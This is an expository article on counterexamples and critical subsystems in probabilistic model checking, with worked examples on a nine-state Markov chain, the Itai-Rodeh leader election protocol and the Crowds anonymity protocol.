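# Counterexamples and critical subsystems for violated probability bounds

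## Why no single run shows that a probability bound is broken

Probabilistic model checking verifies systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance, such as protocols in which computers toss coins, or machines with parts that fail at known rates. An engineer models the system mathematically and states a requirement, for instance that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1. A program called a model checker computes the actual probability in the model and compares it with the bound. When the requirement fails, this number does little to help the engineer find which part of the design causes the failure. A counterexample is a portion of the model's behaviour that is enough on its own to show that the requirement fails. For ordinary requirements it is typically one run of the system, but for requirements about probabilities it usually has to be something larger. Researchers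 have proposed various forms for it over the past two decades, as Hartmanns and Modderman recount in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026).

### "Never" and "at most 0.4"

A safety property, a notion Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977, asserts that something bad never happens. If the property is false, some run reaches a bad state after finitely many steps. That run alone disproves the property, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. For example, if a user of the model checker PRISM requires that a variable x stay at or below 10 and the requirement is false, PRISM displays a path to a state where x is larger, as its manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties* explains.

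Suppose the requirement is that the system reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.4. A run that ends in the bad state does not show a violation, because the requirement allows four such runs in ten. The same run could occur in a system that keeps the bound and in one that breaks it. Whether the bound is broken depends on the total probability of all the runs that end badly. The exception is a bound of 0, which is equivalent to requiring that the system never reaches a bad state, so one bad run of positive probability is enough to show a violation. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) uses this equivalence.

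### Chains, evidence and schedulers

The basic model is a Markov chain, which has a set of states, one of them initial, and fixed probabilities for moving from each state to the next. A path is a sequence of states that the chain can follow, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Here, the target states are the bad ones.

*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) gave the definitions that most later work uses. An evidence is a finite path from the initial state that ends when it first reaches a target. No evidence is therefore the beginning of another, so adding their probabilities never counts a run twice. The probability of reaching a target is the sum of the probabilities of all evidences.

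The strongest evidence is the most probable one. A path-set counterexample to "at most p" is a set of evidences whose total probability exceeds p. A smallest counterexample has the fewest paths and, if several sets tie, the highest total. Han and colleagues illustrate the tie-break with a chain in which five of the evidences have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09, and the bound is 0.5. No two of them add up to more than 0.5. The first, second and fourth add up to 0.52, and the first three to 0.55 (the paper prints 0.56). Both sets have three members, but only the one with the higher total is a smallest counterexample. Han and colleagues prefer it because it exceeds the bound by more, which makes the violation more distinct.

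Many systems also contain choices that no probability governs, such as which process moves next or which action a controller takes. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such systems. In each state, a rule called a scheduler picks an action, which determines the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. A scheduler learned by a machine is usually called a policy. Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced chain.

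*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, a 2014 survey by Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, gives a four-state MDP in which the probability of reaching the target s1 depends on the scheduler. In s0, action a leads to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 with 0.6, while action b leads to s2 with 0.2 and to s3 with 0.8. In s2, action a stays in s2 and action b moves to s1 with probability 1. A scheduler that picks b in both states reaches s1 with probability 0.2, one that picks a in both states with probability 0.4, and one that picks a in s0 and b in s2 with probability 1. A bound on an MDP has to hold under every scheduler, so "at most 0.9" fails here. The counterexample consists of the third scheduler and two paths of its induced chain, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of scheduler is thus part of the evidence, but once it is fixed, the remaining problem concerns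 a Markov chain.

### Two counterexamples in a nine-state chain

Ábrahám and colleagues work through most of their methods on a single nine-state chain, in which s0 is the initial state and s3 is the only target.

| From | To, with probability |
|---|---|
| s0 | s1 (0.5), s2 (0.25), s5 (0.25) |
| s1 | s2 (0.5), s3 (0.5) |
| s2 | s1 (0.5), s4 (0.5) |
| s3 | s3 (1) |
| s4 | s1 (0.7), s3 (0.3) |
| s5 | s6 (1) |
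| s6 | s3 (0.5), s7 (0.5) |
| s7 | s5 (0.25), s6 (0.25), s8 (0.5) |
| s8 | s8 (1) |

From s1, s2 and s4, the chain can only leave to s3, and it does so eventually with probability 1. From s5 and s6, it may instead end up in s8, which it never leaves. Let x be the probability of reaching s3 from s6. Half the time the chain goes there directly. Otherwise it moves to s7, from which it returns to s6 half the time, either directly or through s5. So x = 0.5 + 0.25x, which gives x = 2/3. The probability of reaching s3 from s0 is then 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 · 2/3 = 11/12, a little under 0.92.

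Suppose the requirement is that the chain reaches s3 with probability at most 0.4. The chain violates this bound by a wide margin. The most probable path to s3, called the strongest evidence, is s0 s1 s3, with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The second is s0 s5 s6 s3, with probability 0.125. Two paths tie for third at 0.0625: s0 s2 s1 s3, and s0 s1 s2 s1 s3, which goes once round the loop between s1 and s2. Any two paths have a total probability of at most 0.375, which is within the bound. Adding either of the tied paths to the first two gives 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, so a smallest counterexample has three paths. There are two smallest counterexamples, one for each tied path, and both pass through the same six states: s0, s1, s2, s3, s5 and s6.

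The other way to show the violation is to keep part of the model instead of a list of paths. A subsystem of a chain contains the initial state and some of the other states. Transitions between these states keep their original probabilities, though the definition also allows some of them to be left out, and transitions to states outside the subsystem are removed. If a state loses some of its successors, its remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing probability can be thought of as leading to a dead end. The subsystem is critical if it still violates the bound.

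A critical subsystem is sound evidence that the bound is broken because every path through it is also a path through the whole chain, with the same probability. Hartmanns and Modderman (2025), in *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited (extended version)*, prove the general result that a set of paths is never more probable than a larger set that contains it. The probability of reaching the target in the subsystem is therefore never higher than in the whole chain.

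For the bound 0.4, the smallest critical subsystem consists of s0, s1, s2 and s3. The paths s0 s1 s3 and s0 s2 s1 s3 reach the target without repeating the loop between s1 and s2. Their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.3125. Each extra turn round the loop multiplies a path's probability by 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so including the longer paths multiplies this sum by 1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + … = 4/3. The subsystem therefore reaches the target with probability 0.3125 · 4/3 = 5/12, or about 0.417. No three states are enough, because s0, s1 and s3 give only 0.25 and every other set of three gives 0.

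The subsystem has only four states, while the three paths together use six. However, it takes five of the subsystem's paths to exceed the bound. The most probable ones have probabilities 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.015625 and 0.015625, which add up to 0.40625. The counts differ because of the loop. A subsystem contains it once and covers every number of turns, whereas a path set has to list a separate path for each number of turns.

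The gap widens as the bound rises. The same arithmetic, applied to other bounds on this chain, gives:

| Bound ("at most") | Fewest paths | Their total | Fewest states | Probability in the subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.4375 | 4 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.709 | 5 | 0.75 |

If the bound is 0.2, a single path with probability 0.25 is enough to prove a violation. The proof still depends on that probability, which observing the run once doesn't reveal. If the bound is 0.5, a fifth path is needed, because the probabilities of the four most probable paths add up to exactly 0.5, which "at most 0.5" permits.

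The five-state subsystem in the last two rows consists of s0, s1, s2, s3 and s4, the half of the chain with no escape. It is easy to miss when looking at paths one by one. The second most probable path runs through s5 and s6, so collecting states from the most probable path down adds those two before s4. The resulting six states, with all the transitions between them, reach the target with probability 13/24, about 0.54. State s4 appears on no path more probable than 0.044, but adding it alone to the four-state subsystem raises the probability from 0.417 to 0.75, because paths in that half of the chain then no longer leave the subsystem.

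Whether the number of paths or the size of the subsystem matters more depends on what the evidence is for. Chadha and Viswanathan's *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adopts Edmund Clarke and colleagues' general criteria for counterexamples. A counterexample should explain the violation, cover a large class of properties, and be specific enough to identify bugs while remaining efficient to generate and analyse. An engineer can easily follow a path from start to finish and replay it, but a subsystem is a region of the model, and the reader has to work out what happens inside it. With nine states, both are readable. In large models, the number of paths tends to become unmanageable, which is the main reason Ábrahám and colleagues give for using subsystems.

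### When finitely many paths are enough

The nine-state chain has infinitely many evidences because of its loops, yet three of them were enough for a counterexample. Han and colleagues prove that finitely many are always enough when a bound of the form "at most p" is violated, meaning that the true probability L is greater than p. The probabilities of the evidences are positive and sum to L, so adding them one by one brings the total as close to L as we like. The total therefore exceeds p after finitely many paths, and those paths are a counterexample. The evidences can be added in any order, for instance by length, since Hartmanns and Modderman prove that the weight of any path set is the limit of the weights of its paths up to a given length, as that length grows.

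The number of paths needed to refute a bound has no general limit, and it can grow as the bound gets closer to the true probability. In an example from Katoen and colleagues, a chain stays in its first state with probability 0.2, moves to the target with probability 0.4 and moves to a harmless state with probability 0.4. Its evidences, the paths that reach the target, are "straight to the target", "stay once, then the target", and so on. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.08, 0.016 and so on, each a fifth of the one before. The running totals are 0.4, 0.48, 0.496, 0.4992 and so on, approaching 0.5. Refuting "at most 0.49" therefore takes three paths, "at most 0.499" takes four and "at most 0.4999" takes six.

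The probability is exactly 0.5, so the requirement "less than 0.5" is false. According to *The COMICS Tool* (2012), a counterexample to a strict bound must have a total probability of at least the bound. Every finite set of these runs has a total below 0.5, so the only counterexample is the complete infinite set.

This exception arises only when the true probability equals the bound exactly. If the probability is any larger, the earlier argument applies to strict bounds too. An exact match is unlikely for a bound like 0.4, but "less than 1" is a natural requirement, and systems that retry until they reach the target violate it by matching the bound exactly. Ábrahám and colleagues give a simple example, a state that stays put with probability 0.5 and moves to the target with probability 0.5. The chain reaches the target with probability 1, but any finite set of paths has a total probability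 below 1.

Katoen and colleagues connect the difference to the classical theory of safety. They unfold a Markov chain into the tree of its possible runs, with probabilities on the branches. They call a property safe if every tree that violates it has a finite-depth part that rules out satisfying the property, however the tree continues. On this definition, "at most 0.5" is a safety property, while "less than 0.5" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property (a requirement that something good eventually happens). They also prove that a property is safe exactly when all its counterexamples are finite in this sense. A counterexample to a safe property of this kind is therefore a finite tree, whereas for an ordinary safety property it is a finite run.

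Critical subsystems avoid this difficulty. In the example with the two equal halves, the two states and their transitions form a finite subsystem with the full probability of 1. Likewise, no finite set of paths is a counterexample to the requirement that the nine-state chain reach s3 with probability less than 11/12, but the eight-state subsystem without s8 violates it.

### A number is not yet evidence

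When an ordinary model checker searches for a bad state and finds one, it has also found a path to that state, so producing a counterexample takes little extra work. A probabilistic model checker typically sets up one equation per state, like the equation for x above, and solves them together. For the nine-state chain, this gives 11/12 and a probability for each of the other states, without examining individual paths. According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, a user can write "P=?" in front of a property and the tool returns the probability.

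In a sense, the calculation does cover a counterexample. Hartmanns and Modderman point out that the equations implicitly compute the weight of the set of all evidences, which is itself the largest possible counterexample when the bound fails. This set is useless for diagnosis because it includes every way of reaching the target, important or not. Selecting a small part that still exceeds the bound needs a separate algorithm, either a search for the most probable paths or an optimisation over sets of states.

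Ábrahám and colleagues wrote in 2014 that all algorithms for generating probabilistic counterexamples ran after model checking had finished, and that nobody had found a way to generate them during it. Tools still separate the two steps. Sanan (2024, *Counterexample generation in PRISM*) asked on the PRISM mailing list whether the tool could generate a counterexample. Dave Parker replied for the developers that PRISM did not support counterexamples for probabilistic properties and gave traces only for non-probabilistic ones. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, does have generators, which its documentation lists as a separate group of classes. Some generate sets of paths, and others generate parts of the program that describes the model.

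## Leader election in a ring: counterexamples as sets of paths

Processors in a ring, all running the same program, have to choose one of themselves as leader. Without random choices, processors that start in the same state and move in step would stay in the same state for ever, so no single one could become leader. Itai and Rodeh's 1990 protocol breaks this symmetry with random numbers. *Synchronous Leader Election Protocol (Itai & Rodeh)*, a case study on the website of the model checker PRISM, describes the rules. The N processors share a global clock. At the start of each round, every processor draws an identity between 1 and K, all equally likely. They then pass the identities round the ring. If some identity occurs only once, the processor with the highest such identity becomes leader. Otherwise they all draw again.

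*Diagnosis, Synthesis and Analysis of Probabilistic Models* (Han, 2009) gives two sample draws for four processors and three identities. The draw 1, 3, 3, 1 leads to a new round because 1 and 3 each occur twice. The draw 2, 3, 3, 1 makes the first processor leader, since 2 is the highest identity that only one processor holds.

Han and colleagues used this protocol to measure how large path-set counterexamples become. Their requirement is that the ring elects a leader with probability at most p. This requirement is artificial, since the protocol is meant to elect a leader and does so with probability 1. But it is violated for every p below 1, so they could measure counterexamples at any such bound. An engineer would face the same number of paths if the event were a failure.

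### Turning probabilities into distances

Comparing all possible sets of paths to find a smallest counterexample is infeasible, so Han and colleagues turn the search into a route-finding problem in two steps.

To give all evidences the same end point, the construction adds a new state t and replaces the outgoing transitions of every target state with a single probability-1 transition to t. If the requirement also forbids certain states on the way, the construction makes those states absorbing, so the chain never leaves them. Every path from the initial state to t then corresponds to exactly one evidence, which has the same probability and is one step shorter.

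They then give each transition a length, the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a transition with probability 1 has length 0, one with probability 0.5 has length 0.69 and one with probability 0.25 has length 1.39. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a path's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the most probable path is the shortest. In the nine-state chain of the previous section, the strongest evidence, s0 s1 s3, has length 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39, and the second strongest, s0 s5 s6 s3, has length 1.39 + 0 + 0.69 = 2.08.

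No probability is greater than 1, so no length is negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, requires. The algorithm starts from the initial state and processes states in order of distance. For n states and m transitions, it runs in O(m + n log n) time, so finding the strongest evidence takes little computation even in large models.

Many requirements also limit the number of steps. A round in PRISM's model takes N + 1 steps, for instance, so electing a leader within L rounds means doing so within L(N + 1) steps. Dijkstra's algorithm may return a path that is too long, even when a less probable path would meet the limit. Han and colleagues use the Bellman-Ford algorithm instead. To find the best path to a state v in at most h steps, it takes the best path in at most h − 1 steps to each state u with a transition to v, adds that transition and keeps the best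 result. This takes O(hm) time. If h is at least n − 1, the limit makes no difference because a shortest path never needs to visit a state twice, so Dijkstra's algorithm can be used and is faster. If steps have different weights and the limit applies to their total, the problem becomes NP-complete, a difficulty that comes up again with the lossy channel.

### Listing paths until they exceed the bound

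The strongest evidence, the single most probable path, rarely exceeds the bound by itself. An exchange argument shows which paths to add. Suppose a smallest counterexample has k paths but does not consist of k most probable ones. Then some path outside the set is more probable than some path inside it. Swapping the two keeps the number of paths the same and raises the total probability, so the new set is also a counterexample. Repeating the swap gives a counterexample made up of k most probable paths. It is therefore enough to list paths from the most probable down and stop when their total exceeds the bound. No smaller set is a counterexample, because no set of a given size has a higher total than the most probable paths of that size.

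Many algorithms for finding the k shortest paths between two points need to know k in advance. Here k is known only when the total probability of the paths found passes the bound, so the algorithm must be able to produce one more path on request. Han and colleagues consider two algorithms that can do this. Eppstein's has the best known running time in theory, O(m + n log n + k). The recursive enumeration algorithm of Jiménez and Marzal takes O(m + kn log(m/n)) but is faster in practice.

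Recursive enumeration keeps a set of candidate paths for each state, at most one for each predecessor. When it uses a candidate through predecessor u, it replaces that candidate with one based on the next-best path to u, which it computes in the same way if necessary. In the nine-state chain with the bound 0.4, the target s3 has three predecessors, s1, s4 and s6, and the best paths through them have probabilities 0.25, 0.0375 and 0.125. The algorithm first takes the path through s1. The second-best path to s1 has probability 0.125 and the step from s1 to s3 has probability 0.5, so the new candidate through s1 has probability 0.0625. The algorithm then takes the path through s6, which brings the total to 0.375. The replacement for that path has probability about 0.016, so the algorithm takes the 0.0625 candidate next and stops, because the total of 0.4375 exceeds the bound.

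Han and colleagues knew of no algorithm for finding the k shortest paths under a step limit, so they adapted recursive enumeration by adding the number of remaining steps to the recursion.

| Task | No step limit | At most h steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence | Dijkstra, O(m + n log n) | Bellman-Ford, O(hm) |
| Smallest counterexample | Eppstein, O(m + n log n + k); recursive enumeration, O(m + kn log(m/n)) | Adapted recursive enumeration, O(hm + hk log(m/n)) |

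Han also covers requirements with both a lower and an upper bound on the number of steps, such as reaching the target after at least three and at most four steps. For these, the search joins a path of exactly three steps to a path that covers the remaining steps. Each time it uses such a pair, it adds two replacement candidates, one with the next-best first part and one with the next-best second part.

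All of these algorithms assume that the chain is stored state by state. Ábrahám and colleagues describe methods for chains that are too large for that. Wimmer and colleagues express the chain as a logical formula that is true exactly when its variables describe a path of a given number of steps from the initial state to a target. The program uses a satisfiability solver to find these paths one at a time, excluding each path once it is found, and increases the number of steps by one when none are left. It finds paths in order of length, regardless of their probability, so the counterexample can be larger than necessary. A later version adds the probabilities to the formula and can search for paths above a chosen probability first.

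Günther, Schuster and Siegle also find paths in order of decreasing probability, but they store the chain in compressed form as a decision diagram. After finding the most probable path, they make two copies of the chain. A run starts in the first copy and crosses to the second as soon as it takes a transition that is not on the path already found. Only the target in the second copy counts, so the most probable path in the doubled chain corresponds to the second most probable path in the original. The compressed storage lets the method handle very many states, but each further path requires another doubling, so it cannot handle very many paths. Another approach, used for the airbag controller, builds only the parts of the model that the search needs.

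### Millions of paths from 55 states

PRISM's model of the ring with four processors and two identities has 55 states and 70 transitions. The state in which the processors draw their identities has 16 successors, one for each possible draw. Every other state has a single successor. A path that ends with an election is therefore determined by its draws, so counting these paths means counting sequences of draws.

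Let W be the number of draws in which no identity is unique. The K^N possible draws are equally likely, and K^N − W of them elect a leader. A leader is elected in round R if each of the first R − 1 rounds produces one of the W failing draws and round R produces a successful one. Round R therefore contributes W^(R−1) · (K^N − W) paths, as Han and colleagues show, and each has probability 1/K^(NR).

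With four processors, a draw fails if all four identities are the same, which can happen in K ways, or if the processors form two pairs. There are three ways to divide four processors into pairs and K(K − 1) ways to give the pairs different identities, so W = K + 3K(K − 1). For K = 2, this gives W = 8, so half of the 16 draws fail.

Round 1 then has 8 successful paths with probability 1/16 each, round 2 has 64 with probability 1/256 each, and so on. After six rounds there are 299,592 paths with a total probability of 63/64, or about 0.984. To exceed 0.99, the counterexample needs another 1,509,950 paths from round 7, each with a probability of about one in 268 million. That makes 1,809,542 paths in total. The same calculation for other values of K, with the model sizes from PRISM's page, gives:

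| K | States | Draws per round | Draws that fail (W) | Paths to exceed 0.9 | Paths to exceed 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 16 | 8 | 2,223 | 1,809,542 |
| 4 | 782 | 256 | 40 | 3,903 | 250,684 |
| 8 | 12,302 | 4,096 | 176 | 3,687 | 557,044 |
| 12 | 62,222 | 20,736 | 408 | 18,663 | 4,180,800 |

The count does not simply rise with K, because more identities make each round more likely to succeed, so fewer rounds are needed, but also divide each round into more draws, each less probable. Han and colleagues ran their implementation on the same four cases and likewise saw counterexamples grow to millions of paths. The slope of total probability against the number of paths changed abruptly at the start of each new round.

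The number of paths in a counterexample grows quickly as the bound rises. With two identities, each round covers half of the remaining probability and has eight times as many paths as the round before, so a bound of 0.999 requires about 1.2 billion paths. A faster algorithm would not help much, since any algorithm has to list them all.

The number of paths grows at most exponentially in the product of N and R, because W is less than K^N and so round R can never have more than K^(NR) paths. Han and colleagues call the growth double exponential, because W is itself exponential and is then raised to the power R − 1, but this overstates it. Damman's 2008 thesis on the same algorithms, *Representing PCTL counterexamples*, more accurately describes the growth as exponential. The difference hardly matters in practice, as exponential growth is enough to make the list unreadable.

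A much smaller chain shows the effect of a loop alone. State s always moves to u, and u moves to the target with probability 0.01 and back to s with probability 0.99. The evidences differ only in how often they return to s, and the k most probable ones have a total probability of 1 − 0.99^k. Han and colleagues report that a smallest counterexample to "at most 0.9999" has 689 paths, and Han's thesis repeats this error. Their formula, which has k − 1 in the exponent, gives 918 for that bound and 689 for the bound 0.999. Adding up the probabilities directly gives 917 and 688. A smallest counterexample for this three-state chain can therefore have over nine hundred paths, and an engineer learns nothing new after reading two of them.

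### Regular expressions

Han and colleagues see two problems with such lists: they may not fit into memory, and nobody can understand them. They propose writing the set of paths as a regular expression, the notation that programmers use for text patterns. Writing expressions one after another means that their parts follow in sequence, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a star means any number of repetitions, including none. Each symbol stands for one step and records both the state that the chain enters and the probability of entering it. The states allow a reader to recover the paths, and the probabilities allow a program to compute the total, by rules that Han and colleagues take from earlier work by Daws:

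| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| the empty expression | 1 |
| a step with probability p | p |
| r followed by r′ | value of r × value of r′ |
| r or r′ | value of r + value of r′ |
| r repeated any number of times | 1 / (1 − value of r), or 1 if r has value 1 |

The last rule sums a geometric series, as the previous section did for the loop between s1 and s2. In the nine-state chain, the expression s0 (s1 | s2 s1) (s2 s1)* s3 describes, with seven state symbols, every path that uses only the states s0 to s3. This is the same infinite set of paths as in the four-state critical subsystem. The expression's value is (0.5 + 0.25 · 0.5) · 4/3 · 0.5 = 5/12. The result is exact if all transition probabilities are fractions.

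To build such expressions, the algorithm treats the chain as an automaton and removes its states one at a time. When it removes a state, it connects each predecessor directly to each successor and labels the new connection with an expression for all the paths between them through the removed state. It uses a strongest evidence to choose which states to remove first. Each time a direct connection from the start to the target appears, the algorithm adds its value to the total, stores the expression as one branch of the counterexample and deletes the connection. It stops once the total exceeds the bound.

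The order of removal makes a large difference to the resulting expression. Han and colleagues give a five-state chain that starts in s1 and moves to s2 with probability 0.7 and to s3 with 0.3. From s2 it always goes through s5 to s3. From s3 it stays put with probability 0.5, returns to s2 with 0.2 and reaches the target s4 with 0.3. The bound is 0.7. One order of removal gives s1 (s3 | s2 s5 s3) (s3 | s2 s5 s3)* s4, which has ten symbols and value 1. This expression is easy to read, since it shows the chain returning to s3, directly or through s2 and s5, until it reaches s4. Another order gives two branches with 4 and 13 symbols, whose values are 0.18 and 0.82. Finding the best order is hard in general, since there is no efficient way even to approximate the length of the shortest expression for an automaton. The algorithm therefore relies on rules of thumb.

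Han and colleagues also state that the result is always minimal, meaning that removing any branch would bring the total back within the bound, but their own example contradicts this. One of its two branches has value 0.82, which alone exceeds the bound of 0.7. They argue that the algorithm stops as soon as the total exceeds the bound, but this only guarantees that the last branch is necessary. Lists of single paths avoid the problem because they are in order of decreasing probability, so every earlier path contributes at least as much as the last one, whereas branches can come in any order. A program could fix this by checking at the end whether any branch is superfluous.

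For the ring, the expression consists of a start, any number of failed draws that each lead back to the start, one successful draw and the election. It has to include every possible draw, so it has K^N + 4 symbols. With two identities it has 20 symbols, and with twelve it has 20,740. This is far shorter than the list of paths, but the expression for twelve identities is still unreadable.

The draws can be merged, however, because all failed draws have the same consequences, and so do all successful ones. A standard technique called bisimulation minimisation finds states whose future behaviour is the same and replaces them with a single state, without changing any of the probabilities in question. Writing u for a failed draw and s for a successful one, Han and colleagues obtain

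start (u next start)* s leader

These six symbols suffice for any N and K. For four processors and two identities, u and s each have probability 1/2 and the other steps have probability 1, so the expression's value is 1/(1 − 1/2) · 1/2 = 1. The expression is therefore a counterexample to every bound below 1, and also to the strict requirement "less than 1", which no finite set of paths can refute.

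The ring is a favourable case because all of its complexity comes from interchangeable draws and one loop. The Crowds protocol, covered in the next section, also yields a compact expression, but only after some simplification by hand. Step limits are also a problem, because an expression with a star includes paths of any length. The program therefore has to calculate a separate value for each permitted length, which Han and colleagues say takes a great deal of computation.

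### Grouping paths that differ only in their loops

In a long list, the most probable paths can also draw attention to the wrong part of the system. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008) illustrate this in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* with a small chain that goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Both sides eventually lead to a bad state. On the left, the chain leaves a waiting state with probability 0.5 at each step, so the paths there have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. On the right, it leaves with probability 0.01, so even the most probable path has probability only 0.006. The six most probable paths therefore all go left. An engineer who starts at the top of the list will try to repair the left side, but even a perfect repair leaves the probability of failure at 0.6, above the bound of 0.5.

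A smallest counterexample for this chain has 26 paths, six on the left and twenty on the right. The six left paths have a combined probability of 0.39, out of 0.50 for all 26. Andrés and colleagues would instead report two groups of paths, "right" with probability 0.6 and "left" with 0.4. The "right" group alone is enough to refute the bound.

To form the groups, Andrés and colleagues find the chain's strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. All loops lie inside such components. For each component, the program keeps only the states through which the chain can enter and computes the probability of going from each of them to each exit. It then replaces the inside of the component with direct transitions from entries to exits. The resulting chain has no loops except in states that it never leaves. Each path through it represents a group of original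 paths that behave the same outside the components. Andrés and colleagues prove that the path's probability equals the total probability of its group and that the groups never overlap. The number of groups is always finite. The program can therefore run the same search for shortest paths on the new chain, where Eppstein's algorithm takes only O(m + k) time.

Ábrahám and colleagues apply this to the nine-state chain. One component consists of s1, s2 and s4, and the other of s5, s6 and s7. The three remaining groups are s0 s1 s3 with probability 0.5, s0 s2 s3 with 0.25 and s0 s5 s3 with 1/6. Refuting the bound 0.4 takes one group or three single paths, and refuting 0.7 takes two groups or eleven single paths.

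Andrés and colleagues list five properties that a useful group should have. Its members should give similar information for debugging, and different groups should give different information. A group's probability should be close to the bound, so that the group matters by itself. Groups with a higher probability should point to the behaviour that is more likely to contain errors. There should be finitely many groups. These criteria are plausible, but Andrés and colleagues did not test them with engineers, and their implementation was still preliminary.

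In the ring, grouping by loops and merging equivalent states remove different kinds of repetition. Merging combines the draws but leaves a separate path for each number of rounds. Grouping combines the rounds but leaves a separate path for each successful draw. For four processors and the bound 0.99, the sizes work out as follows:

| K | Single paths | Paths after merging equivalent states | Groups by loops | Both |
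|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,809,542 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 250,684 | 3 | 214 | 1 |
| 8 | 557,044 | 2 | 3,881 | 1 |
| 12 | 4,180,800 | 2 | 20,125 | 1 |

With few identities, most of the repetition comes from the rounds, and either method is enough. Grouping by loops helps much less with many identities, because most of the repetition then comes from the draws.

To show a group to the user, Andrés and colleagues display the group's most probable path in the original system. A path through the loop-free chain may confuse the user, because the original system has no such path.

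A more serious problem arises when most of the system is one large component. The counterexample may then be a single group with probability 1, which shows only that the chain enters the component and leaves it at the bad state. Andrés and colleagues argue that even this is more useful than a long list of paths, because it suggests that the designer forgot an exit to a safe state, whereas a list with a total probability of 0.91 against a bound of 0.9 might only mean that one of the model's probabilities is slightly wrong. Their argument is persuasive if an exit is missing. If the error is inside the component, the group doesn't show where to look, although the program has already computed the probability of getting from each entry to each exit and can show those numbers on request.

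## The Crowds anonymity protocol: smallest critical subsystems

A web server normally receives the address of every computer that contacts it. Crowds, a protocol that Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin published in 1998, hides the sender's address by routing each request through other users' computers. The sender passes its message to a randomly chosen member of the crowd, possibly itself. Each recipient forwards the message to another random member with a fixed probability, usually 0.8 in models of the protocol, and otherwise delivers it. The destination gets only the address of the last member on the route.

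Some members are corrupt and try to find out who sent a message. A corrupt member can see who passed it a message, but not whether that member wrote or relayed it, so a single observation proves little. However, a sender takes part in all of its own sessions and other members only by chance, so over many sessions the corrupt members see the sender most often. *Symbolic Counterexample Generation for Large Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (Jansen, Wimmer and colleagues) treats anonymity as lost once corrupt members have observed the sender twice. The probability of this over a given number of sessions must be at most p.

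### Two sessions in a crowd of three

Han and colleagues' model of Crowds with two sessions has 77 states, or 34 after merging equivalent states. The most probable single path on which corrupt members identify the sender, called the strongest evidence, has probability 1/9. The total probability of identification is 121/441, or about 0.274.

A crowd of three with one corrupt member gives exactly these numbers. Let x be the probability that the corrupt member observes the sender in one session. The sender picks each member with probability 1/3. If it picks the corrupt member, the observation happens at once. If it picks itself, it forwards the message with probability 0.8 and is back where it started, which contributes 0.8x. If it picks the other honest member, that member also forwards with probability 0.8, but handing the message straight to the corrupt member would now expose the wrong person.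 This case contributes 0.8(x − 1/3). Therefore

x = 1/3 + 1/3 · 0.8x + 1/3 · 0.8(x − 1/3)

which gives x = 11/21. Two sessions both end in an observation with probability (11/21)² = 121/441. On the strongest evidence, the sender picks the corrupt member immediately both times, with probability 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9.

All the other evidences include detours through honest members. Each detour multiplies a path's probability by 1/3 · 0.8 = 4/15, while the number of possible routes at least doubles. In a model that records who holds the message, it takes 47 paths to exceed a bound of 0.25 and 701 to exceed 0.27. These paths all contain the same two observations, with different detours in between.

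Larger crowds make the lists of paths much longer. In *Hierarchical Counterexamples for Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues used a Crowds model with 3,515 states and a total probability of 0.235. A smallest counterexample to a bound of 0.15 contains 488,644 paths. Because these paths visit only 1,071 states in total, a critical subsystem presents the same evidence much more compactly.

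### Growing a subsystem path by path

Ábrahám and colleagues describe a general procedure for finding critical subsystems. It starts with only the initial state, then repeatedly adds states and computes the probability of reaching the target without leaving the subsystem, until that probability exceeds the bound. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which states to add.

Global search adds the states on the most probable path, then those on the second most probable, and so on. It uses the same path search as Han and colleagues but can stop much earlier, because a subsystem that contains a loop includes paths that go round it any number of times. It can return more states than necessary. For the nine-state chain with the bound 0.4, it returns six states although four are enough.

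Local search also begins with the most probable path, then looks for the most probable fragment that leaves the current subsystem and returns to it through new states only. In the nine-state chain, it starts with s0 s1 s3. The best fragment is then s1 s2 s1, with probability 0.25, while the detour s0 s5 s6 s3 has only 0.125. Adding s2 raises the probability to 5/12, enough to exceed the bound with four states, the fewest possible. If the bound were higher, the next fragment would be s2 s4 s1, with probability 0.35. Global search takes much longer to find s4 because it lies only on improbable complete paths.

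Jansen and colleagues compared both searches with a plain list of paths on the Crowds model with 3,515 states, with a time limit of one hour:

| Bound | Paths in the plain list | Global search: paths, states | Local search: fragments, states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,974 | 91, 143 | 60, 99 |
| 0.15 | 488,644 | 935, 631 | 98, 171 |
| 0.21 | none within the hour | 3,478, 671 | 326, 670 |
| 0.23 | none within the hour | 151,639, 1,071 | 665, 900 |

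At the bound 0.23, global search spends most of its time on paths that add nothing to the subsystem because they differ from earlier ones only in their detours, while every fragment found by local search adds something new. But at the bound 0.21 the two subsystems are nearly the same size, so the faster search does not always find a much smaller subsystem.

Recomputing the probability after every addition would also be slow. In their experiments with COMICS, a tool that implements both searches, Jansen and colleagues recomputed it after every tenth path until the subsystem had about 95% of the required probability, then after every path.

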